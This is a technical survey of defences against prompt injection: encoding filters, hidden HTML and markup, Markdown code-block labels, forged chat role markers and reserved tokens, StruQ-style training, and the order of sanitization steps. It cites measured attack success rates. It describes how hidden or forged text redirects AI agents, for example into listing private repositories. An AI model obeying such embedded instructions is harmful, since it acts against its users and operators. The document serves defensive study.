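*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained classifier on 100 harmful base64 prompts. The classifier caught all of them after decoding, and 7 percent without it. The search step, as described in the paper, accepts any four base64 characters in a row, which would match almost every English sentence.

Ahmed and colleagues report false positives on 5.4 percent of honest prompts for one of their classifiers. Their figures for the classifier in the base64 test are inconsistent. Its stated precision implies about 120 false positives among 2,000 honest prompts, but they also say that none of those prompts scored high enough to be flagged.

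Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, tested their own filter, which decodes base64, hex, URL encoding and four other formats, then searches the results for 93 patterns. The filter wrongly flagged 6.05 percent of harmless texts. A larger system with different rules had a false positive rate of 1.5 percent counting only the messages it blocked, and 11.7 percent when also counting those it passed to a person to review.

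None of these rates measures how often decoding harms honest encoded content. Ahmed and colleagues used general questions and requests as their honest prompts, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured errors from all their rules together. To find out, an operator would need to test the filter on real attachments, tokens and code samples.

### What Amazon Bedrock Guardrails recommends

In October 2025, AWS advised developers who use Bedrock Guardrails not to try to decode every input. It argues that attackers can combine encodings in too many ways, and that searching for all of them would slow the system and flag product codes, technical documents and code examples. AWS recommends two measures for general use and a third for stricter environments:

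- Let encoded input reach the model, then check the model's answer for forbidden content.
- Block requests for encoded answers, which could otherwise escape that check.
- Where encoded content poses an unacceptable risk, define it as a "denied topic" and block it in inputs and outputs.

The third measure is almost a blanket ban, but its sample definition exempts code snippets, web addresses and text that only discusses encoding. AWS gives no detection or false positive rates for these measures, but it tells developers to test them on honest content that resembles encoded data.

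Checking the answer works best when the harmful content is in the answer itself, such as instructions for a crime. It is weaker against prompt injection in an assistant that can take actions. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant forward a private file, the harm is done even if its reply is only "Your inbox is up to date". The operator of such an assistant has more reason to decode inputs and to require a person's approval before the assistant sends anything.

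## HTML comments, hidden markup and angle brackets

HTML, the markup language of web pages, lets an author keep text off the screen, whereas Base64 only disguises text that people can still see. The simplest way is a comment, which starts with `<!--` and ends with `-->`. A browser doesn't display the text between those marks, but a program that reads the page's source receives all of it.

A filter can't treat HTML comments as a warning sign, because most web pages have them. According to HTTP Archive's *Markup* (2024), 86 percent of mobile pages contained at least one, and 26 percent of pages had a comment with instructions for old versions of Internet Explorer, a browser Microsoft has retired. The sites' owners had probably never removed them.

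### What honest authors hide

Programmers use comments to leave notes for each other. On GitHub, many projects also put comments in their issue templates, the forms that people fill in to report a bug. A comment under the heading "Steps to reproduce" might ask the reporter to list each step and attach a screenshot. People often leave these comments in place, so an ordinary bug report can contain several hidden instructions. The project meant them for the reporter, but a filter that looks for commands in invisible text would find them.

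Pages also contain text for other software. In HTTP Archive's survey, 61 percent of mobile pages had a separate title for social networks to show when someone shares the link. Some pages include structured data, a machine-readable summary for search engines that might give a restaurant's opening hours or a product's price. Those details may be easier for an AI assistant to use there than in the visible page.

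Other text is invisible on the screen but still meant for people. Many blind people use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. A button that shows only a magnifying glass can include the word "Search" for them, and an image can have alt text that describes it. Developers often hide words like the button's "Search" by shrinking the box that holds them to one pixel and clipping off the rest. The more obvious setting, `display: none`, would hide the words from screen readers too.

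That setting also has honest uses, such as a closed menu or an answer that appears when the reader clicks a question. If a shop keeps its returns policy behind a "Show more" button, an assistant that reads only the visible text may tell a customer that the shop has no returns policy.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often web pages contain instructions to AI models. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, which scan for machines connected to the internet.

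Two reviewers then sorted the matches, judging very similar ones together. They counted a match if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, but not if it only quoted or explained one. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

In Common Crawl alone, 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, or 43 percent, were confirmed injections. The false matches included tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers raised the percentage by accepting as genuine every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Without the 5,408 header injections, about 30 percent of the remaining matches were genuine, which is still a far higher share than Nakibly and Babo found in their similar search of GitHub.

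The confirmed injections from all three sources were in these places:

| Place | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| HTML comments | 356 | 2% |
| Comments in scripts and XML files | 319 | 2% |
| Page metadata, such as titles for link previews | 221 | 1% |

The 356 injections in HTML comments came from 203 pages. If 86 percent of the 1.2 billion addresses led to a page with a comment, then about one in five million of those pages had a confirmed injection in a comment. This estimate is rough because HTTP Archive studied a different set of pages and the phrase search missed some attacks. But even if the true number were a thousand times higher, the presence of a comment would be almost no evidence of an attack.

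About 87 percent of the injections were invisible to readers. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which never reach a model if the application passes on only the page's text. To check whether the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements were visible, the researchers opened the pages in a browser in January 2026. By then 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that failed to load. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 (92 percent) were invisible.

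Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help to detect injections. However, they measured how often injections are invisible, and someone designing a filter needs to know how often invisible text is an injection. Some of their tests for hidden text would also match honest pages. One matches elements no more than a pixel wide or high, which developers use for text that is meant for screen readers and hidden from view. Another, which matched 2,397 injections, flags text whose contrast ratio with its background is below 4.5. Accessibility guidelines recommend at least that ratio for normal text, so the test also catches pale grey captions that many people can read.

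Only 13 of the injections were attempts to steal confidential information: nine targeted the system prompt, which holds the instructions from the assistant's operator, and four targeted secrets such as access keys. Website operators had placed 78 percent of the injections on their own sites, often to stop AI companies from collecting the content or to expose automated visitors. One example instructed AI systems that write job applications to include a telltale phrase. The most common wording instructed the model to return random numbers. Such instructions are still prompt injections because no user asked for them, but an assistant that returned random numbers would mostly just produce a useless answer.

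Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections. Blocking injections by phrase may be harder than this suggests, because the researchers could find only wordings close to those on their own list. They describe their count as a minimum. It leaves out disguised instructions, instructions in most languages other than English, and sites that show AI agents a different page from the one everyone else sees.

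### Why plain text can be riskier than HTML

Applications often convert a web page to another format before giving it to a model. To test the effect, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 injections with different wording and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, 5,200 runs in total. They asked each model to summarize the page, then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

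| Format | What the model receives | Runs in which the injection worked | Runs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without HTML | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The source, including tags, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source and the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that plain text loses the signs that someone hid a passage. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence has a one-pixel font or matches its background colour. Once a program strips the markup, the sentence looks like part of the article.

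The HTML result is partly misleading, because the source of a page is much longer than its text. About a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was longer than the model could accept. Without those runs, the success rate rises to about 1.4 percent, still well below the rate for plain text. The length of the source might also make a model less likely to act on any one sentence in it.

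The snapshot had the same success rate as HTML and far fewer errors, which supports the researchers' explanation. But a snapshot may omit text that the browser doesn't display, so in some runs the model may never have received the instruction.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injection in 8 percent of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups. The only closed models in the test were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. These two models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs. In six runs across the whole test, a model recognized the injection but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

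Summarizing a page is also a limited test, because an injection that fails to change the summary might still influence an agent that can send messages or run programs, and vice versa.

An application that needs plain text can look for hidden passages before it removes the markup. It could drop comments and pass on screen-reader text with a note that the page doesn't display it. The model would then receive the word "Search" from the button, as well as a note that an instruction elsewhere on the page was invisible to people.

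### What coding agents remove

Deleting HTML comments from bug reports does little harm to honest reporters. They need the template's comments only while filling it in, and people reading the report never see them. GitHub states that when an issue or pull request comment contains HTML comments, it doesn't pass their text to Copilot cloud agent, its AI coding agent.

Anthropic documents a broader filter for the GitHub action that runs its coding agent, Claude Code. It removes HTML comments, invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes and image alt text, among other things. Removing alt text can harm honest users more than removing comments, because someone reporting an issue may have used it to describe a screenshot. An agent that can't open the image would lose the only description of it.

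These rules are harder to apply to a project's own files. Programmers put licence notices and instructions for other software in HTML comments. If an agent edited a copy of a file without its comments and saved the result, it would delete those comments from the project. A filter can therefore remove HTML comments from a discussion but has to leave them in source code, where an attacker who can change a file could add one.

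Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can make coding agents use a developer's permissions to access sensitive data.

GitHub also uses rules that don't depend on what the text contains. It never passes a comment to Copilot cloud agent unless the commenter has permission to change the project, and it restricts the agent's internet access. Its MCP server, which connects other AI models to GitHub, has an optional Lockdown mode for public projects. According to GitHub (2025), this mode withholds issues and comments by anyone without permission to change the code. That blocks hidden text from strangers however well it is disguised, but it also blocks their honest bug reports, which many open-source projects rely on.

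SamMorrowDrums requested the server's filter in 2025 and warned in the request that applications running agents without human supervision should treat all input from MCP servers as potentially hostile.

Hidden comments can also harm software that involves no AI. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 posts on 61 public projects, most of them made within 43 minutes on September 1, 2026. Each post had a command for the project's server in an HTML comment. The commands could run only if the project's automation inserted the text of a post directly into its own code, and the security company Radware found evidence of this in two cases. A filter in front of an AI model would not have prevented these attacks.

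### Labels on code blocks

GitHub users write in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. They usually mark a block of code with a line of three backticks before and after it. On the opening line they can add a label, such as the name of a programming language, so that GitHub colours the code correctly. GitHub doesn't display the label, so an attacker can put a sentence there for the model to read.

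In GitHub's example, a one-sentence request for a list of the user's private repositories appears above one harmless line of code. The MCP server's filter removes the request and passes on the code.

Deleting every label on code would also remove useful ones. A model can usually recognize a long Python program without a label, but a short snippet may be valid in several languages. In Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, the server rewrites labels that contain words associated with roles or with overriding instructions, and keeps ordinary language names and the code itself.

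A stricter filter could accept only known language names, which are few and short. This would break some honest labels, because some documentation tools also read a file name or a list of lines to highlight from the label. The model could usually do without those details, so it would be reasonable to delete the extra words but not to reject the whole message.

### How GitHub's filter deleted part of the code

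HTML tags use angle brackets, as in `<b>` for bold text. Many programming languages use the same brackets for type parameters, which specify the kind of data something holds. In C++, for example, `vector<int>` is a list of whole numbers.

In March 2026, a user tested GitHub's MCP server by asking an AI agent to repeat a code example from a bug report. The report contained `mut_raw_ptr<int>`, but the agent returned `mut_raw_ptr`. A second model returned the same thing.

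The server's filter, which also removes the zero-width non-joiner from Persian words, had deleted `<int>` before either model received the report, so the models weren't at fault. The server used bluemonday, a library that removes every HTML tag not on a list of permitted tags. Bluemonday doesn't parse Markdown, so it treated `<int>` as an unknown tag even inside a code block. The remaining text gave no sign of the deletion, and an agent trying to fix the bug might have blamed a missing type parameter that was present in the real code.

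GitHub had a similar problem with Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents automatically. The filter cleaned the comments that agents wrote, which left broken code in one agent's post in a public discussion. *Preserve angle brackets in code blocks and inline code spans during sanitization* (2026), a fix that Copilot drafted that March, exempts code from the filter. If the software can't locate the code, it filters the whole text as before, so a parsing failure can damage honest code but doesn't let unfiltered tags through.

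Two programmers proposed fixes for the MCP server. lawrence3699 submitted the first, *fix*, on April 9, 2026. It replaces the angle brackets in code blocks with placeholders, runs the HTML filter, and then restores the brackets. Three weeks later, *fix(sanitize): preserve angle brackets inside code blocks and inline code* (blackwell-systems, 2026) extended the idea to inline code, the short snippets between backticks in a sentence.

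In the table below, [LT] and [GT] represent the placeholders:

| Stage | In a code block | In a sentence without backticks |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | `vector<int>` | `vector<int>` |
| After adding placeholders | `vector[LT]int[GT]` | `vector<int>` |
| After the HTML filter | `vector[LT]int[GT]` | `vector` |
| After restoring the brackets | `vector<int>` | `vector` |

The type parameter still disappears from the sentence without backticks. GitHub's website wouldn't display it there either, because it also treats `<int>` as an unknown tag, so the writer can notice the gap and add the backticks. Inside a code block, the website displays everything, so before the fix a writer couldn't see what the model was missing.

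The placeholders introduced a weakness. Each consisted of letters between two NUL characters (U+0000), which ordinary text almost never contains. But the server didn't remove NUL characters from its input, so anyone could include a placeholder in their text. The HTML filter would find no tag there, and the last step would then turn the placeholder into an angle bracket, so an attacker could create a tag that the filter had never examined.

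Copilot's automated review pointed out the problem on the day of the first proposal. The version by blackwell-systems had the same flaw until a reviewer, jluocsa, described how someone could forge the placeholders to restore a script. The flaw probably added little danger from prompt injection alone, because the forged text would be visible on GitHub's website and an attacker can already write a visible instruction without placeholders. The risk would be greater if another program displayed the filter's output as a web page, where a restored script could run.

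jluocsa suggested three possible repairs. The server could delete all NUL characters before adding its own, look for placeholders in the input and refuse or alter them, or choose random placeholders each time. blackwell-systems took the first option, which jluocsa considered the simplest. It is a blanket ban, but a cheap one, since honest bug reports have practically no use for NUL.

The proposed fixes also relied on simplified rules to decide where a code block ends. A filter that ends the block too early deletes type parameters from real code. Ending it too late leaves in tags and comments that GitHub treats as HTML, so hidden text could reach the model.

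The maintainer who had requested the filter suggested replacing the simplified rules with goldmark, a library that follows CommonMark, a published standard for Markdown. blackwell-systems adopted the suggestion. The new version needed about 40 lines of code instead of 150, and it recognized code that a writer had marked only by indenting it, which the earlier version had missed. The proposal was still open on June 3, 2026, almost three months after the user's test.

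## Role markers and special tokens in chat formats

An AI model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, although users see separate messages. According to *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, every chat model simply continues a sequence, even after training for chat. An application therefore has to join the messages and mark where each one begins and ends, following a pattern called a chat template. Most templates mark these boundaries with special tokens, or reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for structure.

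### A simplified template

OpenAI (2025) describes the chat format of its open gpt-oss models, in which every message has one of five roles. If instructions conflict, the order of priority from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. System messages contain basic settings, and developer messages contain the application builder's instructions. Tool messages contain the output of other programs, such as a web search.

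If a user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the application builds this sequence:

| Order | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that starts a message | Reserved token 200006 |
| 2 | The word "user" | Ordinary text |
| 3 | Marker between the role and the content | Reserved token 200008 |
| 4 | What is 2 + 2? | Ordinary text |
| 5 | Marker that ends the message | Reserved token 200007 |
| 6 | Marker that starts a message | Reserved token 200006 |
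| 7 | The word "assistant" | Ordinary text |

System and developer messages have the same structure and come first. The sequence stops after the word "assistant" so that the model continues with a reply.

Each marker also has a written form made of ordinary keyboard characters, such as an English word inside angle brackets and vertical bars. If an attacker types that form in an email, the tokenizer may turn it into the reserved token. The model could then treat the rest of the email as a new message from someone with more authority.

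Honest writers also type these markers. OpenAI's guide has to print the markers it explains. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the page for OpenAI's tokenizer library, includes two markers in a code example. Programmers also quote markers in bug reports about chat software, and code that prepares training conversations may contain them.

A filter can often recognize a legitimate joiner by the letters on either side, but a quoted role marker and a hostile one can be identical and appear in the same place. A filter can instead distinguish role markers by who wrote them. Only the application's own template has a reason to produce a reserved token, so a context rule can allow the token there and treat the same characters as plain text everywhere else.

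### Refuse, delete or encode

The tiktoken library lets developers choose what happens to a marker in the text. Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*, a copy of an older release on a package-hosting site, explains the settings with a marker that signals the end of a text:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | An error, and no tokens |
| `disallowed_special=()` | Seven ordinary tokens: 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |
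| `allowed_special="all"` | One reserved token: 50256 |

The default refuses text containing special tokens because, according to the file, they can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. This protects developers who haven't thought about the problem, but it blocks the tokens even when the text is honest. If a program used the default and loaded the matching set of special tokens, it would stop with an error on OpenAI's own guide.

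The second setting turns off the error and encodes the marker as ordinary characters, which the model can still read and answer questions about. The third setting is suitable only for text that the application wrote itself. Developers can also allow or forbid individual markers.

The current release, from August 2026, still refers developers to the same file for documentation. LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder* also lists "all" as the default for `disallowed_special` in a tool that splits long documents. A developer who uses that tool to split a manual about chat formats may have to change the setting.

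Deleting the marker avoids the error, but it can also remove what the user is asking about. If a user asks why a program prints a certain marker after every reply, the model receives the question without the marker. Encoding the marker as ordinary characters is better for this user than deleting it or refusing the input.

The application has to encode untrusted text separately. If it joins the whole conversation into one string and then encodes it with special tokens allowed, a role marker in the untrusted text becomes the same special token as one the application added. An older tokenizer in a PyTorch training library uses a safer method. It encodes all the text as ordinary characters, then adds the reserved beginning and end tokens by ID.

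Even the right setting can fail because of a bug. In the older copy of tiktoken, a function that returns tokens as a numerical array always allows every special token once the developer turns off the error, so a developer who wanted ordinary characters would get the reserved token instead. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists a fix to this function's handling of special tokens in version 0.11.0.

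### How much the reserved token matters

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much protection this encoding provides. They gave AI agents tool output containing forged markers and an instruction to use a harmful tool. In one condition the markers became reserved tokens, and in another the same characters became ordinary tokens. A third used plain role labels, such as the word "System" and a colon. The table shows how often the agent obeyed, in 400 cases per model:

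| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, which might have affected the models. To check this, the researchers kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. Success rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the extra length doesn't explain the results.

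Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat reserved tokens as a sign of a new speaker because, in training, those tokens appear only at real boundaries between messages. Qwen3-8B could apparently also infer a new speaker from markers written in ordinary tokens. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning it writes before acting, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent.

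An earlier study of Qwen3-8B found almost no effect from splitting the markers. According to Zhan and colleagues, the study could hardly have shown a difference because the probability it measured was already close to 100 percent.

In longer, multi-step tasks, the encoding reduced successful attacks by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on the larger Qwen3-32B. The encoding is worth using because it barely affects honest writers, but it won't stop most injections by itself. Zhan and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to the defence can regain much of their lost success. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

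### Markers that the usual setting misses

Hugging Face's software has a similar option, `split_special_tokens`, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found that 33 of 67 distinct configurations, used by 255 of the models, don't declare the markers around tool output as special. An agent is likely to encounter text from strangers in tool output, so a developer could turn on the option and still leave an important channel unprotected.

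A developer might try to close the gap by calling the inner part of the tokenizer directly. In the researchers' tests, this dropped spaces at the start of text, discarded accents stored as separate characters, and returned nothing for emoji. The café owner's email could lose the accent in "café" and the whole Welsh flag emoji. A developer who tested only the markers would not notice these losses, because the markers contain none of the affected characters.

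Zhan and colleagues instead remove only the step that recognizes reserved tokens, and use this modified tokenizer for untrusted text. The tokens still decode to exactly the original text. One model they examined, Kimi-K2, has five tool markers in its ordinary vocabulary, so its encoder must also split the text without using those five tokens.

### Lines that begin with "system:"

A tokenizer setting has no effect on plain role labels, because they contain no reserved tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, plain labels worked better than forged markers encoded as ordinary characters.

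Role markers are common in honest text. A server log may have lines that begin with "system:", and an interview about software may put "User:" before each answer. Deleting the markers would make it unclear who said what.

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, chose to add a label instead. The enclawed framework adds security controls to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can use through their chat apps. If a line of untrusted text begins with "system:", "assistant:", "user:", "tool:" or "function:", enclawed puts a visible tag in front of it. The possible responses to an ordinary log entry compare as follows:

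| Response | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Reject the document | Nothing |
| Delete the line | The log without this warning |
| Delete the role label | `disk almost full` |
| Add a tag, as enclawed does | `[USER-CONTENT] system: disk almost full` |

The tag preserves every word, so a false positive does little harm. A long interview would contain many tags, and the assistant might copy some into a quotation. But a program that displays the answer could remove them, whereas it couldn't restore text that the filter had deleted.

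The tag's effect on attacks is less certain. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by the role tags around it, so a visible tag may have only a limited effect on text that sounds like an operator's instruction. The rule also covers only English role names, so it does not affect Spanish interviews or Spanish imitations.

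The rest of enclawed's filter is more likely to damage honest text. Before adding the tags, it deletes several bidi controls and both joiners, which would misspell some Persian words, much as GitHub's filter did. The paper also describes a first step that replaces all ASCII control characters except tabs. Taken literally, this would replace line breaks too, leaving only one line for the later rule to check. The software presumably makes an exception for line breaks.

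Metere reports that the framework passes all 356 of its tests, including 95 simulated attacks on its defences. Such tests can confirm that the filter adds a tag where it should, but they don't measure how often it tags an honest log or interview.

### Training a model to respect the boundary

Reserved tokens can also separate instructions from data if a model learns to follow instructions on only one side of them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to how programmers protect databases by sending a command and the user's data separately instead of joining them into one string.

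The first of StruQ's two parts is a program that deletes any imitations of its reserved tokens from the data, then puts the real tokens around the instructions and the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one imitation can join the text around it into another.

The second part is training. The researchers left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to any data an example included, sometimes with imitation markers. The correct answer follows the real instruction and ignores the added one.

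Chen and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured normal use with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older model. The last row shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tested model:

| Measure | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that copied the separators exactly | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
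| Attacks written by another AI model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attacks optimized using the model's internal values | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Preferred answers in normal use | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, but more than half of the strongest optimized ones still succeeded. StruQ had very little effect on normal use. Only Mistral's score fell, by a little over one percentage point.

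AlpacaEval does not specifically test documents that contain the deleted characters. StruQ's filter also deletes every pair of hash marks, because the researchers found that attackers could use a pair as an imitation marker. Markdown uses hash marks for headings, so the filter would turn a second-level heading (two marks) into ordinary text and a third-level heading (three marks) into a top-level one. Passing StruQ's own paper through the filter would delete the examples of its format. Encoding the reserved markers as ordinary characters would preserve those examples but not the headings, because the hash marks were never reserved tokens.

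As *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out, StruQ also requires retraining, which may be difficult for a company that uses a closed model through an API. Two later methods leave the model unchanged. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) adds a few tokens whose internal values are trained to resist injections. *LTBD* (2026) trains four such tokens, which mark the beginning and end of the instructions and of the data. Both still require access to the model's internal token values, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

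Some developers have built the separation into their models. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to rank system messages above user messages, and both above tool output. The gpt-oss format ranks roles similarly.

Such training is unlikely to make the boundary absolute. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data the same way and nothing else enforces the separation. This supports OWASP's advice to limit what the model can do.

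A strict boundary would also prevent some honest uses. A programmer may ask a coding agent to install a program by following the steps in its README file, which are instructions inside untrusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a more flexible policy requires finding the instructions in the data and then deciding which ones the model should follow. Reserved tokens can mark where the README begins and ends, but they don't identify which steps the programmer would approve.

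## Deleting, replacing or rejecting, and the order of filter steps

Once a rule has found a suspicious token, the filter has to do something with it. Suppose the café owner writes "Our new menu starts Monday", and the word "menu" has a zero-width space (U+200B) in the middle. The owner may have copied the word from a web page whose designer used the character to mark a possible line break. The five basic responses have these results:

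| Response | What the model receives | What the user sees if the assistant quotes it | What a log of the model's input shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | `menu` | menu | `menu` |
| Replace | `me�nu` | me�nu | `me�nu` |
| Escape | `me\u200Bnu` | me\u200Bnu | `me\u200Bnu` |
| Reject | Nothing | An error message | The error, if the operator records it |
| Flag and pass on | `menu`, with the invisible character | menu | What looks like `menu`, and a flag |

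Deletion produces the best-looking text here, but the log doesn't show that anything changed. When deletion turns the Persian for "a letter" into "names of", an engineer looking for the cause finds a correctly spelled word. The replacement character, U+FFFD, shows where a character was but not which one. An escape sequence shows both, but programmers also type `\u200B` when they discuss the character, so the filter has to mark its own escapes differently.

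Rejection works best when the sender sees the error and can correct the text. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires invalid operations requested by an AI agent to be rejected with an error message that explains the problem. The agent can read the message and try again, but the café owner might never learn that the supplier's assistant had refused an email.

Flagging preserves the text but protects nobody unless a later step acts on the flag. Whichever response the filter uses, an operator can log an escaped copy of the original text so that engineers can see which characters arrived.

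### How deletion can create a forbidden string

*Unicode Security Considerations* (Unicode Technical Report 36, or UTR 36) describes a less obvious danger of deletion. In its example, a gateway blocks any text that contains the word "delete". It lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for a noncharacter, a code point that Unicode reserves for programs' internal use. A later program silently removes the X, leaving the blocked word "delete".

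Some versions of Unicode before 5.2 let programs delete noncharacters even if those programs claimed not to change the meaning of the text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* notice, nobody has maintained UTR 36 since 2014, and some of its advice may conflict with newer standards. But its warning against deleting noncharacters still holds. In the current Unicode Standard, the Consortium advises programs to replace noncharacters with U+FFFD rather than simply delete them.

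Replacing a character with U+FFFD keeps the text on either side of it apart, and U+FFFD has no special meaning in programming languages or structured data. A full stop would be a riskier substitute because it can change the meaning of a file name.

The other remedy is to check the text after the last change. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University makes this a rule for Java programmers. Its corrected example first replaces noncharacters with U+FFFD and then searches for a forbidden HTML tag. The proposed fix for GitHub's server was vulnerable to forged placeholders because it used the opposite order, and its last step created angle brackets that the HTML filter had never examined.

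Deleting characters before the check can also make a filter reject harmless text. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0044*, a secure coding guide for Python, notes that stripping characters can turn a harmless string into a dangerous one. For example, if a filter reduces text to ASCII, a meaningless tag whose name ends in a Chinese character may become a real HTML tag, which the filter then rejects.

### Code points that text doesn't need

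Bray and Hoffman (2025), in *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, identify the code points that protocols can exclude outright. Their document, the internet standard RFC 9839, calls three groups "problematic":

- 2,048 surrogates, which have a meaning only in pairs and only in the encoding UTF-16;
- 66 noncharacters;
- 62 legacy controls, which are mostly obsolete codes from before Unicode. The tab and the two line-break characters are not in this group.

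The standard defines three permitted sets. "Unicode Scalars" excludes only the surrogates. "XML Characters" also excludes 29 of the legacy controls and two noncharacters. "Unicode Assignables" excludes all surrogates, legacy controls and noncharacters.

Bray and Hoffman recommend rejecting text that contains problematic code points or replacing those code points with placeholders. They call silent deletion of malformed text a known security risk. The rule against problematic code points applies to decoded data, so a program has to decode any escape sequences before checking for them. JSON, a common data format, lets a sender write any code point as an escape sequence.

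Even the strictest set allows joiners, bidi controls and tag characters, because all of them can be part of useful text. A blanket ban on the problematic code points therefore affects little honest text and leaves the harder decisions to other rules. It does affect some honest documents, because the banned code points include legacy controls. Colored output copied from a terminal contains the escape character, U+001B, and the plain-text editions of older internet standards have a form feed, U+000C, between pages. Replacing these controls does less harm than rejecting the documents that contain them.

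### Why one pass may not be enough

A filter that deletes the word "cat" turns "ccatat" into "cat". StruQ's filter for imitation markers repeats its deletions for this reason. A filter could also reject the result if the word is still there. MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this problem "collapse of data into unsafe value" and lists real cases in filters for file paths and web scripts.

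AWS found a version of this in Java code for removing tag characters. Java stores text in 16-bit units, and a character above U+FFFF takes two of them, a high surrogate followed by a low one. Suppose the pair for a tag character sits between an unmatched high surrogate and an unmatched low one. When the filter deletes the pair, the two unmatched surrogates become adjacent and form a new tag character.

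AWS's corrected code deletes unmatched surrogates as well, and repeats the process until the text stops changing. The repetition is a precaution in this case, because deleting the unmatched surrogates leaves nothing to join. Python doesn't store characters as surrogate pairs, so AWS's Python version needs only one pass.

The corrected Java code also deletes some valid characters, a side effect that AWS doesn't mention. It shortens each code point to 16 bits before testing whether it is a surrogate, so it treats U+1D800, a symbol from a script for writing sign languages, as the surrogate U+D800 and deletes it. It also deletes the 2,048 rare Chinese characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. A test with English text and emoji would not reveal these deletions.

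A loop that only deletes must eventually stop, because the text gets shorter each time. Other changes need more care. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

A sequence of steps may change its own output when run again, even if no single step does. For example, converting "™" to lower case does nothing, but NFKC then replaces it with the capitals "TM", so it takes a second pass to produce "tm". *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), a standard for strings such as usernames and passwords, tells developers to repeat the rules until the result is stable, and to reject the string if it is still changing after three additional passes. An input filter could instead send a message that keeps changing to a stricter check.

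### An order for the steps

These hazards suggest an order in which each step prepares the text for the next:

| Step | Why it comes here | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode character references | Later steps may not recognize a character written as a code | Whether the writer typed the character or its code |
| 2. Normalize | Later rules then have fewer variants to cover | Very little with NFC; superscripts and other styles with NFKC |
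| 3. Remove or mark invisible characters | They can split a word or a tag | Spelling and some emoji, if the filter removes them everywhere |
| 4. Parse the structure | Rules can then treat code, links and comments differently | Any part that the filter discards, such as alt text |
| 5. Match | No later step can create an unchecked string | Nothing |

In HTML, the character reference `&shy;` stands for the invisible soft hyphen. The copy of GitHub's filter on Glama removes invisible characters first and cleans HTML last. When the first step runs, `&shy;` is still five visible characters, so that step doesn't remove it.

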